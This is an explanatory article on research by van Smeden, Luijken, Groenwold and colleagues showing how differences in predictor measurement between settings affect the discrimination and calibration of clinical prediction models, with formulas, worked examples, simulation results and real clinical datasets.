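# Maarten van Smeden on differences in predictor measurement and the transportability of prediction models

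## Prediction models and the measurements they depend on

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns measurements of a patient, such as age, body weight or a blood test result, into a probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Physicians use these probabilities to guide decisions and inform patients. Researchers fit the formula to the records of one group of patients, so its usefulness depends on whether the probabilities are also accurate for other groups.

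Statistics Views' *Layman’s abstract for paper on a measurement error perspective* gives the example of a model whose developers have a nurse weigh each patient on a well-calibrated scale, while the researchers who later test the model ask patients what they weigh. Maarten van Smeden, a medical statistician, and several colleagues claim that this difference alone can make the predicted risks wrong, even if the patients are just the same. In some cases, they claim, the risks are so wrong that the model is no longer clinically useful.

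### From measurements to a probability

Many clinical prediction models use logistic regression, which has this form:

π = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ)))

Here π is the probability of the outcome, and the x's are the predictors, such as patient characteristics and test results. The intercept α sets the general level of risk, and each coefficient β sets how strongly its predictor raises or lowers the risk. The sum α + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ is called the linear predictor. It can take any value, and the rest of the formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1.

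A made-up model has weight as its only predictor, with an intercept of −6 and a coefficient of 0.05 per kilogram. A patient who weighs 100 kg has a linear predictor of −1 and a predicted risk of 27%. If the same patient reports a weight of 94 kg, the linear predictor becomes −1.3 and the predicted risk drops to 21%. The formula doesn't account for how the weight was obtained.

The way predictors are measured can change at each stage of a model's use. In derivation (also called development or training), researchers estimate α and the β's from patients whose outcomes they know. In external validation, they apply the unchanged formula to patients from another place or time and compare the predicted risks with what happened. In implementation, clinicians use the model in practice. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance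 under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, point out that predictors may be measured the same way in derivation and validation but differently in practice. A good validation result then does not establish how well the model will perform in practice. A model's transportability is how well it keeps its performance in a new setting.

### Measures of performance

Discrimination is the ability to separate patients who have the outcome from patients who do not. It is usually measured with the c-statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the c-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model that predicted double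 everyone's true risk, say 10% instead of 5% and 40% instead of 20%, would have the same c-statistic as a model that predicted the true risks.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in every 100 should turn out to have the outcome. Two numbers describe it, and both come from a second, small regression in the validation data, in which researchers regress the observed outcomes on the model's linear predictor (lp):

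logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + b × lp

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and Y is 1 for patients with the outcome and 0 for the others. The calibration slope is b, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, while a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept a of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 88% have an actual risk of 73%, and patients with a predicted risk of 12% have an actual risk of 27%. Calibration-in-the-large is the value of a with b fixed at 1. It is ideally 0; a negative value means that the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive value means that it underestimates risk.

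The Brier score measures overall accuracy as the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. For a predicted risk of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the outcome occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Because the score also depends on how common the outcome is, some studies report a scaled version. They divide the Brier score by that of an uninformative model, which gives every patient the average risk, and subtract the result from 1, so higher is better.

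### The usual explanations for a disappointing validation

Prediction models often perform worse on new patients than on the patients they were developed on. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, give the two common explanations. One is overfitting. A model with many coefficients that was developed on few patients will partly fit chance patterns in its dataset, and its predictions for other patients will be too extreme. The other is a difference in case-mix, the distribution of patient characteristics in a setting. If a model relies heavily on age and is used in a clinic where nearly everyone is over 75, age does little to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

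Case-mix and predictor measurement can both differ between settings, but the statistics that researchers use to compare two groups of patients cannot isolate case-mix. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give the example of a linear predictor that varies less at validation than at derivation. The new patients may be more alike, or they may be as varied as the original patients but measured differently. The data alone look the same in either case, and an analyst who knows only about case-mix will probably attribute the difference to it.

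### "If it predicts, it predicts"

Measurement was left out of the list for a respectable reason. Epidemiologists who study causes worry about measurement error because it biases coefficients. Random noise in an exposure tends to pull the estimated effect toward zero, though van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that this rule has many exceptions. Van Smeden summed up the attitude to prediction models in a 2019 thread: "If it predicts, it predicts". These models are not meant to estimate causal effects, so their coefficients only have to produce accurate risk estimates, and biased coefficients may do that well.

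Suppose that true weights in some population follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 kg and a standard deviation of 15 kg, and that a crude scale adds random noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 kg. Patients with a reading of 100 kg then have an average true weight of only 96 kg, because lighter people whose reading was too high outnumber heavier people whose reading was too low. In a model fitted to the crude readings, the coefficient for weight is therefore roughly a fifth smaller than the coefficient for true weight. The smaller coefficient is the right one for a doctor who has only the crude reading, and "correcting" it would make the predictions worse for everyone who keeps using the crude scale.

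So a prediction model uses its predictors as measured, error included, and one fitted to noisy inputs is right for equally noisy inputs. Luijken, Song and Groenwold fully accept that predictions from error-prone measurements can also be correct in other settings if the degree of error there is similar. Khudyakov and colleagues had already shown mathematically in 2015 that measurement error leaves calibration intact in the derivation sample.

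The proviso fails if the next hospital has a better or worse scale. With a better scale, a reading of 100 kg means a true weight close to 100 kg, so the discount built into the coefficient is too large; with a worse one, it is too small. Statisticians had noticed this problem in general terms. An abstract on Carnegie Mellon University's website, for a talk on joint work with Raymond Carroll and Peter Hall, describes prediction from a future error-prone measurement as complicated when its errors are distributed differently from those in the original data. In medicine, Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012) had simulated random and systematic error in self-reported height and weight for a model of diabetes risk, in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*. But Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues interpreted the earlier results on clinical models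 as describing performance within one sample, and found that nobody had formally quantified the effect of a change in measurement between settings.

### A model of the measurement itself

To describe such changes, they borrowed a taxonomy of measurement error from Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*. Let X be a more exact measurement of a predictor, such as weight on a scale, and W a more pragmatic one, such as self-reported weight. For a single patient the relation between them is

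W = ψ + θX + ε

where ψ (psi) is a constant shift, θ (theta) stretches or shrinks the values, and ε (epsilon) is random noise with a mean of zero. If ψ is 0, θ is 1 and the noise is absent, the two measurements agree. When the noise is independent of X, the variance of W is θ² times the variance of X, plus the variance of the noise. In much of the literature on measurement error X stands for the error-free truth. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues deliberately ask for less, since clinics can hardly ever obtain error-free measurements and may not even want them.

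Measurement error is purely random when ψ = 0 and θ = 1, so that W differs from X only by the noise ε. For example, someone who steps on the same scale several times gets slightly different readings. A clinic with a less precise scale has a larger variance of ε, but its readings are still correct on average.

Systematic error has an additive form, ψ, and a multiplicative form, θ. When a hospital replaces its blood glucose monitor with a differently calibrated one from another manufacturer, every reading may shift by the same amount, ψ. Self-reported weight is the standard example for θ. People tend to understate their weight, heavier people especially, which makes θ smaller than 1. With θ = 0.94 and ψ = 0, a person who weighs 60 kg reports about 56 kg, and a person who weighs 100 kg reports 94 kg, the figure in the made-up example above.

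Measurement error is differential when ψ, θ or the variance of the noise differs between patients with and without the outcome. Recall bias is the familiar source, because people who already have a disease search their memory harder for what came before it. Measuring the predictor before the outcome does not rule out differential error, and van Smeden and colleagues count the belief that it does among their "five myths" about measurement error. People with a strong family history of a disease, for example, may report it more accurately, and they are also more likely to get the disease later. Using a prediction model can also create differential error. Physicians who know that weight is a predictor in the model may weigh a patient when they suspect the disease and accept a self-reported weight when they do not.

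The equation assumes a straight-line relation and a continuous predictor, and some of the differences that Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues collected from published studies do not fit it neatly. "Hypertension" can mean an untreated blood pressure of at least 140/90 mm Hg or the use of drugs for high blood pressure. The cut-off for a long hospital stay, a predictor of readmission, may vary by country. A single experienced physician, blinded to the outcome, may read every PET scan in a research project, while a multidisciplinary team may read them in routine care. In such cases, the taxonomy is more useful for showing what to look for than for calculation.

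### Error within a setting, heterogeneity between settings

The same equation serves two purposes, and the older view wrongly treats them as one. The 2019 paper applies the term "measurement error" within a single setting, where researchers have both X and W for the same patients. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues give a simple example in their 2020 paper, using body mass index for 1,264 participants in NHANES, an American health survey, both as measured by an examiner and as reported by the participants. They fitted a model for early-stage diabetes to each version, and the two models gave different distributions of the linear predictor for the same people.

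Predictor measurement heterogeneity occurs when a predictor is measured one way at derivation and another way at validation or in practice. X now stands for the more precise of the two measurements, whichever setting it is used in, and ψ, θ and ε describe how the measurements differ between settings. Two hospitals that use equally crude scales have plenty of measurement error but no heterogeneity. If a model is derived from self-reported weight and validated with a good scale, there is less error at validation than at derivation, but there is still heterogeneity. "If it predicts, it predicts" is a sound answer to concerns about error within a setting, but it does not resolve the question of heterogeneity.

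### Van Smeden and the three papers

Van Smeden earned his doctorate in medical statistics and epidemiology at Utrecht and was a senior researcher at Leiden University Medical Center from 2017 to 2020, according to Utrecht University's *Maarten van Smeden*. The three papers on predictor measurement date from those years. Rolf Groenwold co-wrote all three, and Kim Luijken is first author of two. Van Smeden is now an associate professor of epidemiologic methods at the Julius Center of UMC Utrecht, where he heads the research program in methodology, according to UMC Utrecht's *Maarten van Smeden*.

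In the earliest paper, *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability* (2019), Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues derived an expression for how a change in the measurement of one continuous predictor affects the AUC of a logistic model. They illustrated it with data from patients suspected of having deep venous thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein.

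Later in 2019, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues extended the question to calibration and the Brier score, using formulas and simulated patients. Ben Van Calster and Ewout Steyerberg were among the co-authors, and van Smeden was last author. In the third paper, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues, with van Smeden as third author, examined whether the effects are large enough to matter with real patients and existing models. They used data on ovarian cancer, Lynch syndrome (an inherited disposition to bowel and other cancers) and early pregnancy.

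## How a change in measurement alters discrimination and calibration

### Discrimination

If a model has one predictor with a positive coefficient, a higher reading always means a higher predicted risk. The c-statistic, or AUC, is then the chance that a random patient with the outcome (a case) has a higher reading than a random patient without it (a noncase). Suppose that readings follow a bell curve within each group. The difference between the two patients' readings then follows a bell curve too. Its mean is the difference between the group means, and its variance is the sum of the group variances. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

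AUC = Φ((mean in cases − mean in noncases) / √(variance in cases + variance in noncases))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two groups have the same mean, the AUC is Φ(0), or 0.5.

In their 2019 paper, Luijken and colleagues insert the measurement model W = ψ + θX + ε into this formula. With the subscript 1 for cases and 0 for noncases, the AUC for the pragmatic measurement W becomes

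AUC = Φ(((ψ₁ + θ₁x̄₁) − (ψ₀ + θ₀x̄₀)) / √(θ₁²s₁² + σ₁² + θ₀²s₀² + σ₀²))

where x̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the more exact measurement X, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Noise appears only below the line, so more of it always pulls the AUC toward 0.5. A constant shift that is the same in both groups cancels out above the line. A common θ cancels too if there is no noise, because it multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor.

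The expression that Pajouheshnia and colleagues had derived a few months earlier has the same implications. Their example of a predictor for deep venous thrombosis is D-dimer, a protein fragment that enters the blood when a clot breaks down. The expected AUC is lower in a setting that measures D-dimer with more noise. A constant error does not affect the AUC if it is the same in cases and noncases. They add that the effect of more complex differences in measurement is hard to predict, and that such differences can even increase the AUC.

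Differential error can increase the AUC. If a predictor has a mean of 1 in cases and 0 in noncases, with a variance of 1 in both groups, the AUC is 0.76. If cases over-report the predictor by 0.5 and noncases report it correctly, the AUC rises to 0.86. If cases under-report it by 0.5, the AUC falls to 0.64. Recall bias can therefore inflate the AUC when researchers question patients after the diagnosis. Clinics may be unable to reproduce that AUC because their patients don't yet know whether they have the disease.

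However, a wider spread of readings can also accompany better discrimination. Pajouheshnia (2018), in *Prognostic Research in Treated Populations*, reviewed 112 external validations of three cardiovascular disease models and found signs that the c-statistic was larger where patients and their measurements varied more. Real differences between patients and noise both widen the spread, but real differences make it easier to tell cases from noncases, while noise makes it harder.

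### Calibration: a worked example

The effect on calibration is easiest to see in a made-up example, which is not from the papers. Half of the patients are cases. The predictor X again has a mean of 1 in cases, a mean of 0 in noncases and a variance of 1 in both groups. Because the groups are equally large, the log odds of being a case are the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves at x:

logit(π) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

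So the correct model has an intercept of −0.5 and a coefficient of 1, and its AUC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76.

Now a second hospital adopts the model, but its test adds noise with a variance of 1. The variance of the readings in each group doubles to 2, and the AUC drops to Φ(1/√4), or 0.69. The same calculation as before, with a variance of 2, gives the correct model for the noisy readings w:

logit(π) = 0.5w − 0.25

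The hospital uses w − 0.5 instead, which is twice the correct value for every patient, so the calibration slope is 0.5. A patient with a reading of 3 gets a predicted risk of 92% when the correct risk is 78%, and a patient with a reading of −2 gets 8% when the correct risk is 22%. These predictions are too extreme because part of an extreme reading is now noise, but the model still weights the whole reading as information about the patient.

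Swapping the two hospitals reverses the error. A model derived from the noisy readings has the formula 0.5w − 0.25. At the hospital with the precise test, it separates patients better than it did at derivation, with an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.69, but it gives nearly all of them the wrong risk. Its calibration slope is 2, and a patient with a reading of 3 gets a predicted risk of 78% when the correct risk is 92%.

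A constant shift in a predictor's measurement changes calibration-in-the-large but not the AUC or the calibration slope. Suppose the second hospital's test has no extra noise but reads 0.5 too high for everyone. The AUC is still 0.76 and the slope is still 1, but every linear predictor is 0.5 too high, so calibration-in-the-large is −0.5. A patient with an actual risk of 50% gets a predicted risk of 62%.

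### Refitting and transporting a model

These results seem to contradict *The impact of covariate measurement error on risk prediction* (Khudyakov, Gorfine and colleagues, 2015), which compared an expensive, error-free predictor with an inexpensive, error-prone substitute. The substitute lowered the AUC and raised the Brier score, sometimes dramatically, but the model that used it was "very well calibrated".

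The two results don't contradict each other, because the analyses used different coefficients. Khudyakov and colleagues looked at a model fitted to the error-prone predictor, which in the worked example is 0.5w − 0.25, the correct model for the noisy readings. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method for logistic regression, also guarantees a calibration slope of 1 and a calibration-in-the-large of 0 in the data used for fitting. Refitting therefore hides the calibration problem, because the new coefficients adjust for the noise in the readings. A hospital that adopts a published model does not refit it, so it applies coefficients fitted to someone else's readings to its own.

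Luijken and colleagues compared refitting a model with transporting it unchanged in a simulation with a million patients. They used the same population at derivation and validation and changed only the predictor measurement, so neither case-mix nor overfitting could explain the results. When they refitted the model to each new measurement, the calibration slope was always 1. When they transported it unchanged, the slope was below 1 if the validation measurement was less precise and above 1 if it was more precise. The c-statistic changed in much the same way under both procedures, which is unavoidable with one predictor because both models rank patients by their readings. A researcher who checks only the c-statistic therefore cannot tell a correct model from one whose predictions are far too extreme.

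The Brier score isn't a reliable alarm either. In this simulation, the total score differed little between the refitted and the transported model, because two changes largely offset each other. Luijken and colleagues show this by splitting the score into two parts, with y for the outcome (1 or 0) and π for the predicted risk:

Brier score = mean of (y − π)(1 − 2π) + mean of π(1 − π)

The first part, calibration, is zero on average for a perfectly calibrated model. The second part, refinement, is the expected score if the predicted risks are exactly right, and it gets smaller as the risks move toward 0 or 1. In the worked example, the transported model predicts a risk of 92% for patients with a noisy reading of 3. The refinement part for this prediction is 0.07, which looks excellent, but the calibration part is 0.12. The total is 0.19, compared with 0.17 for the correct prediction of 78%.

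Khudyakov and colleagues conclude that reducing measurement error will improve risk prediction unless the error-prone and error-free predictors are very closely related. That is true if somebody refits the model to the better measurements. A hospital that buys a more precise test and keeps the old formula will rank its patients better, but its predicted risks will be too close to the average.

### An earlier test with fixed coefficients

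In their diabetes study, Rosella and colleagues kept the coefficients constant when they added error, because in practice everyone uses the same risk equation. In effect, they transported a model from one measurement to another, seven years before the 2019 papers. The view that earlier studies described performance within one sample therefore seems too narrow for this study.

Their results largely agree with the formulas. Under the most severe noise, the c-statistic fell from 0.69 to 0.55 in men and from 0.72 to 0.63 in women, and the model failed a standard calibration test more often as the noise grew. Systematic error lowered the c-statistic by at most 0.01. But when everyone under-reported their weight by 3 kg, the model passed the calibration test in only 7% of the simulations for men and 2% for women.

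The only real disagreement is over whether noise changes the average predicted risk. Rosella and colleagues found that noise raised it by up to about one percentage point, although they had expected no effect. In the 2019 simulations by Luijken and colleagues, noise did not affect calibration-in-the-large. The likely reason is how common the outcome was. About half of the patients in the simulations had it, as in the worked example, so risks that are too high and risks that are too low balance out. In the earlier study by Rosella and colleagues, only 7% to 9% of people developed diabetes. At low risks the logistic curve bends upward, so a reading that is too high raises the predicted risk more than an equally large error downward lowers it. Noise alone can therefore make a model overestimate risk on average when a disease is uncommon. If only one patient in ten in the worked example were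 a case, the second hospital's noise would raise the average predicted risk from 10% to about 12.5%.

### The 2019 simulations

Luijken and colleagues covered 432 scenarios in their main simulations, with 2,000 patients for derivation and 2,000 for validation. They repeated the validation 10,000 times per scenario. They used large samples to keep overfitting from affecting the results.

In the single-predictor scenarios, the true predictor had a standard deviation of 1, and each extra unit quadrupled the odds of the outcome. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 at derivation, and 0.5, 1 or 2 at validation. The validation measurement could also have a constant shift of 0.25 and a θ of 0.5 or 2.

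When the predictor was measured the same way in both settings, performance carried over almost perfectly, with a c-statistic of 0.70 in both and a calibration slope of 1.00, even though all the readings contained noise. With noisier readings at validation, the c-statistic fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73, and the slopes were between 0.25 and 0.43. With more precise readings at validation, the c-statistic rose from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78, and the slopes were between 2.16 and 3.16.

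These ranges combine the effect of noise with that of θ. The table separates the two effects for the scenarios without a constant shift. Each row averages over three combinations of noise levels, and the rows with a θ of 1 show the effect of noise alone.

| Precision at validation | θ at validation | c-statistic at derivation | c-statistic at validation | Calibration slope | Brier score at derivation | Brier score at validation |
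|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.590 | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.281 |
| Lower | 1 | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 | 0.204 | 0.257 |
| Lower | 2 | 0.745 | 0.726 | 0.43 | 0.204 | 0.232 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.635 | 0.81 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.217 | 0.218 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.96 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Higher | 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.681 | 3.15 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
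| Higher | 1 | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 | 0.230 | 0.220 |
| Higher | 2 | 0.655 | 0.781 | 2.16 | 0.230 | 0.203 |

With extra noise alone, the calibration slope was 0.38, so a predicted risk of 90% corresponded to an actual risk of about 70%. The Brier score was 0.257. Because half of the patients had the outcome, giving every patient a risk of 50% would score 0.25, so on average the transported model was worse than no model. The noisy readings still had predictive value, since models fitted to equally noisy readings scored 0.230. The transported model did worse because its coefficients had been estimated from less noisy readings.

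More precise readings improved both the c-statistic and the Brier score, and only the calibration slope of 3.11 showed that the transported model was poorly calibrated. At that slope, a predicted risk of 60% corresponds to an actual risk of about 78%. Models fitted to the precise readings had a Brier score of 0.204, compared with 0.220 for the transported model, so much of the benefit of the better measurement was lost.

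In the rows with a θ of 2, stretching the scale helps to distinguish cases from noncases because the simulations add the noise after the stretching. The differences between patients double while the noise stays the same. A change of units would stretch the noise as well, so it would not change the c-statistic, but it would still ruin the calibration of a formula that was not adjusted for it.

The constant shift of 0.25 made the models overestimate risk and had almost no effect on the other measures. Calibration-in-the-large was about −0.22 for models derived from the more precise readings and −0.08 for those derived from the noisier ones. Noise at derivation shrinks the coefficient, so a shift in the readings moves the linear predictor less.

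In the differential scenarios, measurement precision differed between cases and noncases. One scenario resembles physicians weighing only the patients they suspect of having the disease. Readings were equally precise in both groups when the model was developed, but those of cases became more precise at validation. The c-statistic rose from 0.71 to 0.73, and the calibration slope was 1.29.

A slope below 1 is also a classic sign of overfitting, which statisticians often prevent with shrinkage, a method that pulls the coefficients toward zero. Luijken, Groenwold and van Smeden (2018), in *Impact of non-transportable diverse measurement of predictors on performance of prediction models*, found that shrinkage methods such as ridge regression can lessen or worsen the effect of a change in measurement. The worked example suggests why. The coefficient of 1 is twice as large as it should be at the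 hospital with the noisy test, so shrinking it helps, but the coefficient of 0.5 is already too small at the hospital with the precise test, so shrinking it makes the error larger. Developers who do not know how clinics will measure the predictor cannot tell which case applies.

The simulations are much better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size in practice. At the highest noise level, noise made up 80% of the variance of the readings, and few clinicians would rely on such a test. A θ of 0.5 would mean that the weights people report differ by only half as much as their real weights.

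The effects of a change in measurement were largest in the single-predictor model. Models with two predictors performed better when the measurement of only one changed than when both did. The correlation between the predictors, which ranged from 0 to 0.9, made little difference, but it was always the same at derivation and validation. Most clinical models have more than two predictors, so the harm from a change in one of them depends on how much that predictor contributes to the linear predictor.

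## What happened with real clinical data

To find out how much a realistic change in measurement matters, Luijken and colleagues turned in their 2020 paper to patients whose records contained the same predictor measured in two ways. They used three datasets:

- 5,914 women with a mass near the ovary, a third of whom had cancer. Two models, with 12 and 6 predictors, estimate the risk that the mass is malignant.
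- 19,866 patients with colorectal cancer, 10% of whom carried a mutation that causes Lynch syndrome. The model estimates the risk of a mutation from sex, age at diagnosis and family history.
- 75 women at an early pregnancy unit. The model estimates the chance of an ongoing pregnancy in the womb from the pregnancy hormone hCG, using its level at the first visit and its change over the next 48 hours.

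All four models are existing prediction models or adaptations of them.

### The same patients, measured twice

The researchers chose nine pairs of measurements. For each pair, they derived a model from one measurement and applied it, unchanged, to the other in the same patients. They did the same in the opposite direction, which makes 18 tests in all. They repeated each test in 500 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random, with replacement, from the original patients. The spread of the 500 results shows how uncertain each estimate is.

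Both sides of the comparison use the same patients, with the same ages, diseases and outcomes. Only one column of the dataset differs, so case-mix cannot explain the result. The researchers also corrected for overfitting.

In each cell of the results table, the number before the slash is for a model derived from measurement A and applied to measurement B, and the number after it is for the reverse. Locules are the compartments of a cyst.

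| Dataset | Measurement A | Measurement B | Calibration-in-the-large | Calibration slope | Change in c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | Largest diameter of the tumor | Mean diameter | 0.06 / −0.09 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Ovarian | Largest diameter of the solid part | Mean diameter | 0.13 / −0.16 | 1.03 / 0.94 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Ovarian | Diameter of the solid part, capped at 50 mm | No cap | −0.44 / 0.22 | 0.71 / 1.08 | −0.009 / 0.000 |
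| Ovarian | Blood flow scored 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Scored 1 or 4 only | −0.12 / 0.04 | 0.85 / 1.04 | −0.008 / 0.001 |
| Ovarian | At least 10 locules | At least 5 locules | −0.21 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.002 / −0.003 |
| Lynch | Colorectal cancer in first- and second-degree relatives | First-degree only | 0.41 / −0.41 | 1.05 / 0.94 | −0.007 / 0.007 |
| Lynch | Endometrial cancer in first- and second-degree relatives | First-degree only | 0.04 / −0.05 | 1.00 / 0.99 | −0.001 / 0.001 |
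| Pregnancy | hCG in serum | hCG in urine | −0.70 / 1.43 | 0.50 / 1.67 | −0.080 / 0.083 |
| Pregnancy | hCG in serum, one test kit | Another test kit | 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.01 / 0.86 | 0.013 / −0.014 |

### A forgotten cap, a shorter family history and a urine test

The larger ovarian model treats any solid part wider than 50 mm as 50 mm wide. Luijken and colleagues point out that users can easily forget this cap. If they do, a 120 mm solid part adds 2.4 times as much to the linear predictor as the developers intended. Without the cap, the average diameter rises from 19 to 28 mm and the standard deviation nearly doubles, from 21 to 39 mm. The predicted risks become too high on average (−0.44, which means the actual odds of cancer are about two-thirds of the predicted odds) and too extreme (a slope of 0.71).

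The mistake lowers the c-statistic by only 0.009, from 0.94. The harm comes from applying coefficients for one version of the diameter to values of the other, as in the worked example. The uncapped diameter is not itself a poor predictor, since a model fitted to it also has a c-statistic of 0.94.

The Lynch syndrome model counts relatives with colorectal cancer, giving half weight to second-degree relatives such as grandparents and aunts. A clinic that records only parents, siblings and children will enter a lower number for many patients. In the data, the average count fell from 0.64 to 0.45, and the model underestimated the risk, with a calibration-in-the-large of 0.41. At that value, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of about 14%. The calibration slope stayed close to 1.

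The same change in the family history of endometrial cancer had almost no effect. Few patients had relatives with the disease, so the average fell only from 0.10 to 0.07.

The largest effects came from hCG. On the model's logarithmic scale, the urine values were higher than the serum values and varied more. A model fitted to the urine values also predicted less well, with a c-statistic of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for serum. When the researchers entered urine values into the serum model, it overestimated the chance of an ongoing pregnancy, and the slope was 0.50. When they entered serum values into the urine model, the slope was 1.67. The worked example with the noisy and precise tests shows the same pattern.

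Serum was the better test, and using serum values in the urine model also raised the c-statistic by 0.08, to about the level of the model fitted to serum. The urine model therefore ranked the women more accurately, but its overall predictions got worse. Its scaled Brier score fell by 0.12, from 0.27, because the actual odds of an ongoing pregnancy were about four times the predicted odds.

That last result is uncertain, however. Its interval runs from −0.72 to +0.17, and the paper's scaled Brier scores have some oddities. One is only a slip in the text, which describes 0 as perfect and 1 as uninformative, although higher scores are better under the paper's formula.

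The scaled Brier scores are also odd. When the Lynch model derived from first-degree relatives received the full family history, its score rose from 0.14 to about 0.30. But a model fitted to the full family history scores only 0.16 in the same patients, and a transported model that overestimates risk can hardly be almost twice as good. The scores would make sense if the researchers had based the uninformative model's score on the average predicted risk instead of the actual frequency of the outcome. That method raises a model's scaled score when it overestimates an uncommon outcome and lowers it when it underestimates one. If they used it, the reported fall of 0.12 in the pregnancy example is too large, and the score may not have fallen at all. The simulations and formulas are better evidence that ranking and accuracy can diverge.

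### How much of the headline survives

In the abstract, calibration slopes range from 0.50 to 1.67, calibration-in-the-large from −0.70 to 1.43, and changes in the c-statistic from −0.08 to +0.08. All six extremes come from the switch between serum and urine in 75 women. The intervals are wide, from 0.22 to 0.91 for the slope of 0.50 and from 0.83 to 3.47 for the slope of 1.67. The second interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no miscalibration in the slope.

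In the two large datasets, the slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.08, and 12 of the 14 were between 0.94 and 1.08. The c-statistic always changed by less than 0.01. The average level of risk did change, with calibration-in-the-large more than 0.2 from zero in 5 of the 14 tests, and those results are precise. The conclusion that a change in measurement can "substantially" affect a model is therefore fair for calibration, especially for the average risk, but the large datasets don't support it for discrimination.

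Luijken and colleagues give several reasons why discrimination changed so little, although their simulations had shown larger effects. They changed the measurement of only one predictor at a time, and they expect a larger combined effect when several change together. They also tested each model on the patients used to develop it. The c-statistic depends only on the order of patients' predicted risks, which may make it less sensitive to changes in measurement. The first reason probably matters most, because the larger ovarian model has 12 predictors, and the other 11 keep most patients in the same order when one diameter is measured differently.

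Switching measurements affected calibration more when the predictor was strongly associated with the outcome, and when the two measurements were less closely correlated after accounting for the outcome and the other predictors. Mean and largest tumor diameter differed by 13 mm on average, but their correlation was 0.98, and switching between them had little effect on the model. Using ridge regression did not change the results.

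Only one of the nine pairs involves a change of laboratory kit, perhaps the most familiar form of the problem. The two hCG kits agreed closely, and the authors describe the effect as minimal. But with 75 women, the interval for one of the slopes runs from 0.48 to 1.78, so a serious effect remains possible. A hospital can also change its whole record system. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which proposes a standard record of every use of a medical model, describes such a change at the University Hospital of Bern. Researchers had trained two models on the hospital's older records to predict circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. In 2024 the hospital adopted a new data management system, and the researchers had to revise how its data mapped to the models' inputs. They tested the models on past patients from the new system and ran them silently for a brief period before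 a trial of the alerts began.

The 2020 study also can't show how often such changes happen. The researchers created the mismatches by swapping columns, and the ovarian data came from a project that had taken unusual care to standardize measurements across its centers. The study covered only diagnostic outcomes and logistic regression models.

### Published validations

In *Empirical evidence of the impact of study characteristics*, Damen, Debray, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019) gathered 224 published external validations of ten prognostic models, including the Framingham model for heart disease and EuroSCORE for death after heart surgery. They recorded how each validation's design differed from the original study's and tested whether each difference was associated with better or worse performance.

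Validations that had replaced or dropped a predictor tended to have lower c-statistics, as did those where it was unclear whether the researchers had measured all predictors correctly, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results for case-mix were clearer. Validations with the same eligibility criteria as the original study had higher c-statistics than those with narrower criteria, a difference equivalent to a rise from 0.70 to 0.74. Validations in several centers had lower c-statistics than those in a single center. Damen and colleagues suggest that the centers may have defined and measured predictors differently, but they had no direct evidence for this.

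This is weak support for the measurement hypothesis, but the study was not a strong test of it either. It grouped dropped predictors with replaced ones, and there were too few well-reported validations to separate the effects of individual design features. More importantly, it had to use the c-statistic and the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, because the original studies almost never reported a calibration slope. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, with van Smeden as last author, observe that calibration is usually more vulnerable than discrimination to differences between places and times. The effect should therefore be largest on calibration, where the published data are sparsest.

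### A model that learned from the scanner

In the studies so far, the way a predictor was measured interfered with the information in it, but a model can also use the measurement process itself as information. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York health system. It detected fractures with a c-statistic of 0.78. The same image features also predicted the scanner model almost perfectly (c-statistic 1.00) and whether the physician had marked the order as a priority (0.79).

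To find out what the fracture predictions relied on, the researchers built new test sets in which patients with and without a fracture were similar. Matching on age and sex left the c-statistic at 0.76, and also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital-process variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than chance. The network had apparently learned which patients and scanners were associated with fractures, but little about the fractures themselves.

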